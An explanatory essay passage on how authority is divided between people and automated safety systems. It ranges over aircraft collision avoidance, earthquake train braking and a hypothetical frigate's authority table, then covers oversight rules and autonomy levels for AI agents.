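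A crew that follows the rule is safe only if the other crew does too, or at least does not manoeuvre opposite to its advisory, and many crews do not comply. *What's Going On Up There?*, by the Eurocontrol specialists Drozdowski and Michalski, reports on radar data covering nine million flight hours in Europe. Pilots followed only 38 per cent of advisories, and in 58 per cent of cases they made no suitable response or flew the opposite way. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the pilots' and controllers' associations IFALPA and IFATCA, puts the share who flew the opposite way at 34 per cent.

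If two crews each behaved like this independently, both would follow their advisories in about 14 per cent of encounters (0.38 × 0.38), and in about 26 per cent (2 × 0.38 × 0.34) one would comply while the other did the opposite, as at Überlingen. These are not collision rates, because many of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, and the other aircraft may not have TCAS. Compliance was much better twelve seconds after the advisory, though pilots still weren't flying almost a third of advisories correctly. Twelve seconds is about a third of the time that TCAS allows at high altitude.

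*TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020) presented the first results in September 2020, so the data are from before then. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol admitted that its study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether poor compliance makes flying less safe. The study found cases where a wrong response had left the aircraft much closer together, but too few for a statistical conclusion. It also didn't examine why pilots failed to comply. Some may have been slow, while others may have seen the other aircraft and judged the manoeuvre unnecessary. The remedy depends on the reason, so the figures alone don't show whether more training would help.

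A crew also cannot comply with an advisory it never receives. According to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, about 50 aircraft a day were flying with TCAS set to warn of traffic but not to issue instructions.

Engineers have tried to make the system less dependent on both crews obeying it. Before the accident, they had developed a software change that could have helped at Überlingen. In Eurocontrol's simulation of the encounter, the modified system reversed its first advisory, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new instruction. A reversal is risky, though, because the disobedient crew may change their minds at the same moment, and the Tupolev's pilot did briefly ease the descent.

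Another approach is to remove the need for the pilot to respond. 50SKYSHADES's *Risks From In-Flight Pilot Error Persist* describes an aircraft maker's system that flies the avoidance manoeuvre automatically. The company introduced it partly because it feared pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

F-16 pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. To prevent this, the US Air Force uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). When the system predicts an imminent impact, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It does not wait for approval, which an unconscious pilot could not give. A conscious pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

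In May 2016, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Air Force Reserve Command contrasts this with a 2001 crash that killed a test pilot and a photographer in a jet without the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which account for three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

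The laboratory helped develop the system, and its 98 per cent figure is an estimate of what the system can do. Counting saves also requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done, though that is easy when the pilot was unconscious. The test record is reassuring, with Air Combat Command reporting 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. The system was still in service in 2026, when Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* showed a technician maintaining its parts.

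Auto GCAS can let the pilot override it because the ground, unlike another aircraft, does not manoeuvre. A pilot who overrides it wrongly may crash, but a crew that follows its own judgement instead of TCAS can also turn another crew's correct response into a collision. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to act, so it seldom interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. TCAS has to act earlier because it depends on two crews, who both need time to respond.

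### Slowing trains before the ground shakes

An earthquake's first waves travel faster and usually do less damage than those that follow. Sensors in an earthquake warning system detect the first waves and send an alert, which can slow a train or close a valve before the stronger shaking arrives.

The time available to brake depends mostly on the train's distance from the earthquake. Suppose the damaging waves travel at 3.5 kilometres a second and the system needs seven seconds to detect the earthquake and send the alert. The waves reach a train 20 kilometres away in less than six seconds, before the alert does. They take almost 29 seconds to reach a train 100 kilometres away, which leaves about 22 seconds to brake. A controller who took ten seconds to approve the braking would use nearly half of that time.

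BART, the rail network of the San Francisco Bay Area, does not wait for a person's approval before slowing its trains. An alert from the US government's ShakeAlert system automatically slows them to 27 miles an hour, according to BART's *October 16* (2025), which announced a drill. After an earthquake on 2 February 2026, BART ran its trains at reduced speed while inspectors checked the tracks. Hoodline's *East Bay Quake Jolts Commute as BART Slows Systemwide* (2026) reports delays of up to 20 minutes. BART's notice to passengers did not specify whether the automatic system or staff had slowed the trains. BART reports that the system activated correctly in the Napa earthquake of 2014, but no trains were running at the time. These events are better evidence that the precaution causes little disruption than that it has prevented an accident.

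A magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Kumamoto, Japan, on 28 July 2026 was a harder test. Seven passengers on two bullet trains were hurt, according to the railway's figures in Yicai's *日本熊本县地震致7名新干线乘客受伤 多地交通受阻* (2026). Ynetnews' *Dozens trapped after powerful Japan earthquake collapses mall, derails train* (2026) carried first-day reports that a high-speed train had derailed and tipped over, but early accounts of disasters are often wrong. Tuoi Tre News' *All Kyushu Shinkansen sections reopened after July Kumamoto quake* (2026) reports that the last closed section of the line reopened on 18 September. It isn't clear how much automatic braking reduced the injuries.

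Japan's longer record is encouraging, though earthquake alerts explain only part of it. No bullet-train passenger has died in a collision or derailment in 62 years, according to Garralda (2026), in *Las claves del tren bala en Japón*. She attributes this to separate tracks, automatic train control and maintenance as well as the alerts.

### Five sensors and no earthquake

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people in California and Nevada of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that had not happened. *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), from the US Geological Survey, which runs the system, traces the error to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of the same communications problem, a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local noise. Software safeguards failed to reject the readings.

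Staff are on watch at all hours, but they checked the data only after the alert had gone out, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). The agency announced the cancellation on social media at 8:45 a.m., in a message reproduced in SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada Appears to Have Been* (2025). The recorded harm was mainly confusion among the public and emergency managers, which members of Congress complained about in *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). People who receive false alerts may also be slower to respond to a real one.

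A railway that slowed its trains because of this alert would have lost a few minutes. A gas company that closed its valves across a city might have needed days to inspect buildings and restore the supply, so it has more reason to have a person check the alert first. The five readings were also weaker evidence than five independent readings would have been, because three of them shared a fault.

### When a fixed order of precedence fails

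TCAS could also fail because of bad or missing data. It relies on the altitude that the other aircraft's transponder reports, and it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. If the reported altitude is wrong, both crews could follow its instructions exactly and still fly towards each other.

A general permission to overrule TCAS would be a poor remedy, because a crew in doubt has perhaps half a minute and can't know what the other crew will decide. Although automation bias makes people accept bad advice, they also reject sound advice on misleading evidence, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency cooling. It is safer to list the exceptions beforehand and tie each to something the crew can recognise immediately. Regulators can then check that an exception for one crew does not defeat the other crew's manoeuvre.

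The automatic system's precedence should also end once people have time to think. After TCAS announces "clear of conflict", the controller can direct both aircraft again. BART's trains slow automatically in an earthquake, but people inspect the track before normal service resumes.

On the Shadwell, no rule settled whether the officer's or the computer's instruction should prevail. When the officer turned on continuous water mist in a storeroom, the computer switched it back to intermittent spraying. The designers could have made the officer's setting hold for five minutes, after which the computer would have needed permission to change it. The officer would then have known whose instruction was in force. For the fire main, where closing one valve changes the pressure everywhere, they might have let the computer finish isolating a break before accepting a change to any single valve.

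## How can a tiered scheme be written down and tested?

A navy can write a tiered scheme as a table with one row for each action, then test it by running the same emergency with and without working communications. To fill in the table, the navy has to decide beforehand what the machine will do when nobody answers. Official rules on human oversight mostly leave that decision open. Recent proposals for AI agents are more detailed, but they rely more on analysis and surveys than on trials.

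### An authority table for a frigate

The two tables below illustrate a tiered scheme for an imaginary frigate at battle stations. The 60 °C setting comes from the Shadwell, and the time budget for mist comes from the missile timetable. The other figures are invented. The first table covers what the captain decides before a fire.

| Action | Trigger | Time budget | Can people undo it? | Who pre-authorizes it? |
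|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a break in the fire main | Two sensors show falling pressure | 2 min | Yes, in about a minute | The captain |
| Spray mist above or beside a fire | The compartment reaches 60 °C | 10 min above, 14 min beside | Yes, apart from water damage | The captain |
| Start the smoke fans | Two detectors show smoke in a passageway | 3 min | The fans stop at once, but smoke may have spread | The captain, subject to a veto |
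| Cut power to a burning switchboard | Heat and a short circuit | 15 min | Yes, but the crew may have to restart pumps by hand | Nobody |
| Release suffocating gas in the engine room | Mist has failed for three minutes | 20 min | No | Nobody |
| Flood the magazine | Two sensors show the wall above its temperature limit | 4 min | Not during the battle | The captain, if nobody answers and the magazine has no people in it |

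The second table covers what happens after the trigger.

| Action | Who may approve, veto or override | Timeout | Default on lost contact | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the break | The damage control officer, or a repair party leader at the valve, may override | None | Isolate it | Pressures and confirmed valve positions |
| Spray mist | The damage control officer, or a party leader in the compartment, may override | None | Spray | Temperature and measured water flow |
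| Start the fans | The damage control officer may veto, and a party leader may override at a local switch | 15 s | Start them | Smoke readings and any veto |
| Cut the power | The damage control officer must approve | 60 s, then ask the captain | Leave it on | What will lose power, and who saw the list |
| Release the gas | The captain must approve after a headcount, and anyone in the engine room may stop the countdown | None, keep asking | Do not release it | The headcount, the order and the countdown |
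| Flood the magazine | The captain must approve, or the damage control officer if the captain is silent | 60 s for the captain, then 45 s for the officer | Flood it after both timeouts | Wall temperatures, requests and answers |

Several entries address problems from earlier cases. The water-flow record would show a dry pipe like the Shadwell's, the list of what will lose power guards against a mistake like the one on the Bonhomme Richard, and the countdown gives the warning that came too late on the Nerpa.

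Some entries should be harder to change than others. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) separates the fixed limits on a machine from the authority that people reallocate while it is working. On the frigate, the damage control officer might lengthen the 15-second wait for the fans during a fire, but nobody should be able to remove the headcount for the gas in a hurry. The paper's categories were built from 361 requirements for human-robot teams and then fitted 412 of 448 requirements from a separate collection. They therefore cover most of what engineers already ask for, but this is not evidence that teams with such requirements are safer.

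### One fire, with communications and without

Suppose a missile sets fire to the communications centre, breaks the fire main and starts a second fire in the engine room. Nobody is in the magazine. In one test run, every link works. In the other, the blast cuts all links between the local controllers and the people in the control room and on the bridge, so the crew have to carry messages on foot.

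| Minute | Event | Links working | Links cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:20 | Two sensors show a break in the fire main | The controllers close the valves by 1:20 and report it | The controllers close the valves by 1:20, but the control room doesn't know which hydrants are dry |
| 2:00 | Smoke reaches a passageway | The officer sees on camera that a door to the fire has jammed open, and vetoes the fans | The fans start at 2:15 and draw more smoke in. A party leader switches them off at 4:00 |
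| 3:30 | The room above the fire reaches 60 °C | Mist starts | Mist starts |
| 5:00 | A switchboard catches fire | The officer sees that a fire pump would lose power, has another started, and approves the cut at 6:10 | The power stays on until a runner brings the officer's approval at 11:00 |
| 8:00 | The magazine wall passes its limit | The captain knows that a hose team is cooling the wall, and refuses at 8:20 to flood the magazine | Nobody answers, and the controller floods the magazine at 9:45 |
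| 10:00 | Mist has failed in the engine room | A headcount shows one sailor missing. Rescuers bring the sailor out, and the crew releases the gas at 14:30 | A runner brings the headcount and the captain's order, and the crew releases the gas at 20:00 |

The valves and the mist worked equally well in both runs because neither needed an answer from a person. The broken links delayed the power cut by nearly five minutes and the gas by five and a half, but both delays were within the time budgets.

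Losing the magazine was worse. The ship survived but could no longer fight, even though the hose team had the wall under control. Flooding was still a reasonable default, because the controller couldn't know about the hose team, and an unattended wall might have led to an explosion. But the run showed a gap in the table. A switch beside the magazine could let the party leader delay the flooding once, by one minute, and the controller could cancel the flooding if the wall had cooled by then. If it hadn't, there would still be 75 seconds for the flooding to take effect.

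The fans also need a better trigger. A sensor on the door could have kept them off without anybody's veto.

### What current rules require

The three official rules in the next table are a useful comparison because each deals with who oversees a machine, but none would cover this frigate's fire main. The US directive applies to weapons, the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the code of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, applies to cargo ships.

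| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it names | What people must do or be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The January 2023 version, which the president ordered the Pentagon to revise by early September 2026 | Senior officials who oversee development, testing, fielding and use | Judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law since 2024, with start dates that depend on the kind of system | No particular tier | Understand, override and stop the system |
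| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | The ship's master | Supervise the system, verify its decisions and intervene |

Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the operating environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. This is pre-authorization in the frigate's table. The directive names officials who are far from the battle and refers to commanders and operators only in general terms, so it does not settle which officer on a ship should hold a veto.

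The directive's wording may not last, because the memorandum that ordered the revision also requires annual reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the existing version works.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override the system, and stop it. For some systems that identify people biometrically, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, the organisation using the system chooses the overseers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu,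 Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Act for requiring human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for many high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so operators need to check the date for their own kind of system.

The IMO's code comes closest to naming a tier. *New international framework to regulate MASS*, by IFSMA, the federation of shipmasters' associations, explains that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not aboard. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* reports that the crew who manage the ship, on board or remotely, should be able to verify decisions the system initiates and intervene if necessary. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous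 Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft, notes that the code covers remotely operated and autonomous ships even if they carry a crew.

Naming the master settles who is responsible, but not what the ship should do if the master is ashore when the link fails. A table like the frigate's would usefully supplement the code.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), but shipowners don't have to follow it unless a national authority makes it compulsory. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes it as goal-based: an autonomous ship must be as safe as people would expect a conventional one to be. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would take effect on 1 January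 2032. The years before then should produce operating experience, and in December 2026 a working group was due to start planning how to collect it.

### Numbered levels for AI agents

Two proposals from 2026 treat an AI agent's autonomy as authority that people grant in steps. Hsu and colleagues wrote theirs for banks and similar firms. The other, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* by Zhao, Qian and colleagues, surveys systems that help engineers keep online services running.

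| Level | Zhao and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scores or ranks the data it receives | Reads or suggests, but takes no action |
| 1 | Retrieves information and recommends | Helps with single actions that a person starts |
| 2 | Chooses its own queries but changes nothing | Carries out a task in steps, and a person approves every material action |
| 3 | Prepares or carries out a limited action that a person has explicitly approved | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a defined hazard arises |
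| 4 | Investigates and carries out reversible actions that people approved in advance | Acts within fixed limits without approval, and a person learns of it afterwards |

Approval of each action is level 3 on one of the newer scales, level 2 on the other, and level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's. A contract that specifies "level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless it also names the scale. Neither newer scale has a separate level for a veto, so the frigate's smoke fans would not fit neatly on either.

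Zhao and colleagues keep authority separate from ability. At each moment t, any action the agent takes without a new human decision must belong to a permitted set, A(t). More evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but it cannot add actions to that set. On the frigate, a controller that was 99.9 per cent sure the engine room was empty still couldn't release the gas by itself.

The survey also grades each system by what researchers have tested it doing, not by what its designers intend. Of the 22 systems in its audit that use language models, 14 only advised people and six investigated without changing anything. The other two could change the service they were managing, within tight limits. The evidence for one was a user study, and for the other it was tests in simulated services. Neither had the survey's highest grade of evidence, a controlled comparison in live operation that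 measures both recovery and side effects.

The survey is useful evidence of how little authority researchers have tested in published systems. It may understate what companies use, because it left out claims that appeared only in marketing, and companies may not publish their most capable systems. It also doesn't test whether organisations that adopt the five levels have fewer or shorter failures.

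Unusually, a firm qualifies for level 2 under the financial-services proposal only if its logs show that people really review what they approve. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as level 3 whatever its settings are. The evidence includes how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen showed them exactly what the action would affect. The firm may also test reviewers by planting harmless but materially wrong proposals and intercepting them before they take effect.

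A firm that claims a level for its agent must also specify where the agent works, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it. Hsu and colleagues judge that, by type of action alone, an agent that reads data by itself is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They also think a level 4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a level 3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

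Evidence for each part of the claim can come from the firm's own documents, its own tests or an independent assessor's tests, and the whole claim gets the grade of its weakest part. If outside testers had checked the frigate's valves but paperwork was the only evidence that its officers review requests carefully, the whole scheme would get the lowest grade. This is sensible because good valves do not make up for officers who approve requests carelessly.

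The proposal builds on well-established research into automation bias, but it is a working draft, circulated for comment in September 2026. It describes tests but reports no results showing that the levels reduce losses. US banking agencies have not provided an alternative, and in April 2026 they left AI agents out of their guidance on managing model risk.

### Who can actually make the action happen?

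A table lists the authority people are supposed to have, but someone may have another way to cause the same action. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a method for finding these other ways. The analyst lists every way to bring about an action, including software updates, overrides and recovery procedures, and works out which people or organisations control each step. The result is a set of minimal groups, each of which can cause the action and contains no smaller group that could.

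The intended route to flooding the frigate's magazine requires a hot wall and an order from the captain or the damage control officer. But a maintenance contractor with access to the controller's settings could lower the temperature limit below the wall's normal temperature and disconnect the link. The controller would then flood the magazine after 105 seconds of silence. The contractor is therefore a minimal group of one, although no row mentions contractors. The captain could block this route by requiring a second person to confirm any change to the limit.

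Wu and colleagues treat control of the record as a separate authority. On the frigate, an officer who approves power cuts should not be able to edit the log of those approvals.

Their main case is a security protocol from Havenlon, the company that employs them. The protected action ordinarily needs five independently controlled parties, but a route that replaces a digital certificate needs only three, so a backup procedure can weaken a safeguard. The analysis covers only the design on paper, and the method can't guarantee that the analyst has found every hidden route. A navy should therefore also have people try to set off the dangerous actions without permission.

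### Simulating the chain of command

The US Navy's Damage Control Response Simulator, or DCRSim, was a prototype that let researchers change a ship's chain of command and rerun the same fire. *Quantitative Assessment of Manned Damage Control Performance* (Hoover, Farley and colleagues, 2009) describes how the simulator represents each sailor separately, with a skill level, protective equipment and limited knowledge of the damage. At each step, a physical model updates the fire and smoke. Sailors report what they have found, and a simulated officer ranks the reports and assigns tasks. A sailor given a task then has to dress, collect equipment, reach the scene and do the work, and may be hurt. Sailors can also act without orders, for instance by putting out a small fire.

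Researchers can simulate a ship's crew and change the number of sailors, who reports to whom, and whether messages get through. Hoover and colleagues wanted these features because older methods left out lost messages and bad decisions, so the simulated crew nearly always succeeded. In a fire hazard analysis for a new ship, a crew performing at its best could prevent the critical events, but even modest delays allowed potentially catastrophic damage.

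Small losses at each handover add up. On the Shadwell, an order to a hose team passed through four handovers. If each handover lost 5 per cent of messages (an invented figure), about 81 per cent of orders would arrive. A request sent up the same path would get an answer back only about 66 per cent of the time. Giving the team leader authority to act would remove the need for both the request and the answer.

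DCRSim's task times also help set time budgets. A highly skilled crew isolates a broken fire main by hand in 3 minutes, an average crew in 10 and a poor one in 22. The planners of the 1998 trials wanted the job done within 8 minutes, so an average crew working by hand would miss that target even if no approval were needed.

The "high" and "low" times are the fastest and slowest from the 1998 trials, so they may reflect luck or the location of the break as much as skill. Hoover and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully checked the prototype's figures. DCRSim also left out supervisory control systems, so testing the frigate's table would have required adding a simulated controller that follows the rows, loses its link and sometimes receives false readings.

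### Exercises and planted errors

A live exercise can show whether people notice that something has failed, which a simulator can only assume. The Shadwell trials tested false sensor readings but not lost links or missing people. The frigate's crew should practise with all three:

- Links: cut them without warning, then restore them partway through to see whether two people give conflicting orders.
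- People: have an umpire tell the captain to stop answering, and measure how long the crew takes to notice and transfer command.
- Sensors: give several of them the same fault, since a rule that requires two readings offers little protection if one fault corrupts both.

Each of these can be intact or not, which gives eight combinations. Running each combination five times would take 40 exercises, so most should be run in a simulator. A ship could still practise each loss separately and then all three together.

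A fair test needs more than one crew. Hoover and colleagues list twelve series of Navy trials in which teams' effectiveness ranged from poor to excellent, with no apparent link to whether they had worked together before. Senior instructors and officers did poorly in one series, while a reserve ship's crew did excellently in another. Communication also tended to improve during a week aboard the Shadwell, so results from the end of the week may overstate how well a crew would fight a real fire on its first day.

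Testers can plant errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Suppose they plant 20 wrong requests in a drill and block each one before it can do harm. The officer objects to 18, but only 12 of the objections arrive in time. The officer has caught 90 per cent of the errors but would have stopped only 60 per cent of the wrong actions. The second figure matters more for the ship's safety. With only 20 errors, the officer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent.

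| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | Time from request to answer, with unanswered requests counted separately | Leaving out unanswered requests makes a crew look faster |
| Rejection rate | Rejections divided by requests | It is low when the machine is accurate and also when nobody checks |
| Catch rate | Planted errors that drew an objection, divided by all planted errors | It includes objections that came too late |
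| Wrong actions stopped | Planted errors stopped in time, divided by all planted errors | Crews may behave differently if they know that a drill contains errors |
| Time to competent control | Time from a request for help until the person is managing the problem well | Observers may disagree about when that happens |

Hsu and colleagues recommend the last measure for agents that hand work back to people. A quick acknowledgement may mean only that the person pressed a button.

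Showing that serious errors are rare takes far more tests than a crew can run. In the earlier gas example, letting the machine act alone was better only if it was wrong less than about 1.5 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was below that, engineers would need about 200 independent test decisions to release gas, all of them correct, because 0.985²⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. A simulator could easily run that many, but the result would cover only the kinds of fire and fault its designers included.

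### Keeping the table current

A detailed table can become wrong without anyone editing it. Contractors may move a cable, or the ship may sail with extra people aboard. The problem is worse for AI agents that keep a memory. Richard and colleagues point out that such a system can change from one week to the next with no declared update. They recommend stating in advance when test evidence will expire and making someone responsible for the uncertainty that tests can't remove.

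Hsu and colleagues propose that a claim about an agent should become void after certain changes, such as new powers or the loss of a critical control. If a change affects only part of the claim, the firm could retest just that part. They also suggest that the claim should expire after a set number of days unless someone renews it.

If rows of the frigate's table also expire, the table should specify a fallback for each action. The system could still close valves and spray mist, with a warning to the captain, but could lose its permission to flood the magazine when no one answers.

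### Blurred responsibility and overused powers

Dividing decisions among many people can let each of them shift the blame. If the magazine floods needlessly, the captain can blame the silent link, the damage control officer can blame the captain's default, and both can blame the engineer who chose the temperature limit. Naval law holds the captain responsible for the ship regardless, but that does little to correct any mistake the engineer made. Another column could name the person who set each trigger, and the record could show what each person knew at the time. A vague arrangement would not make responsibility any clearer. On the Bonhomme Richard, conflicting instructions put different people in charge of the same fire.

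If a busy crew has fewer questions from controllers to answer at battle stations, it might also declare battle stations early or stay there too long for convenience. The captain can limit this by tying each emergency power to a measured hazard, ending it automatically and reviewing every use. The one-hour reporting rule for US nuclear plants is a similar check.

Such reviews could make people reluctant to take the early action that the table is meant to allow, particularly if a captain punishes every false alarm. The Ohio calculation suggested that many needless precautions can be worth accepting to prevent one disaster. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the evidence at the time met the trigger, even if the fire turned out to be small.
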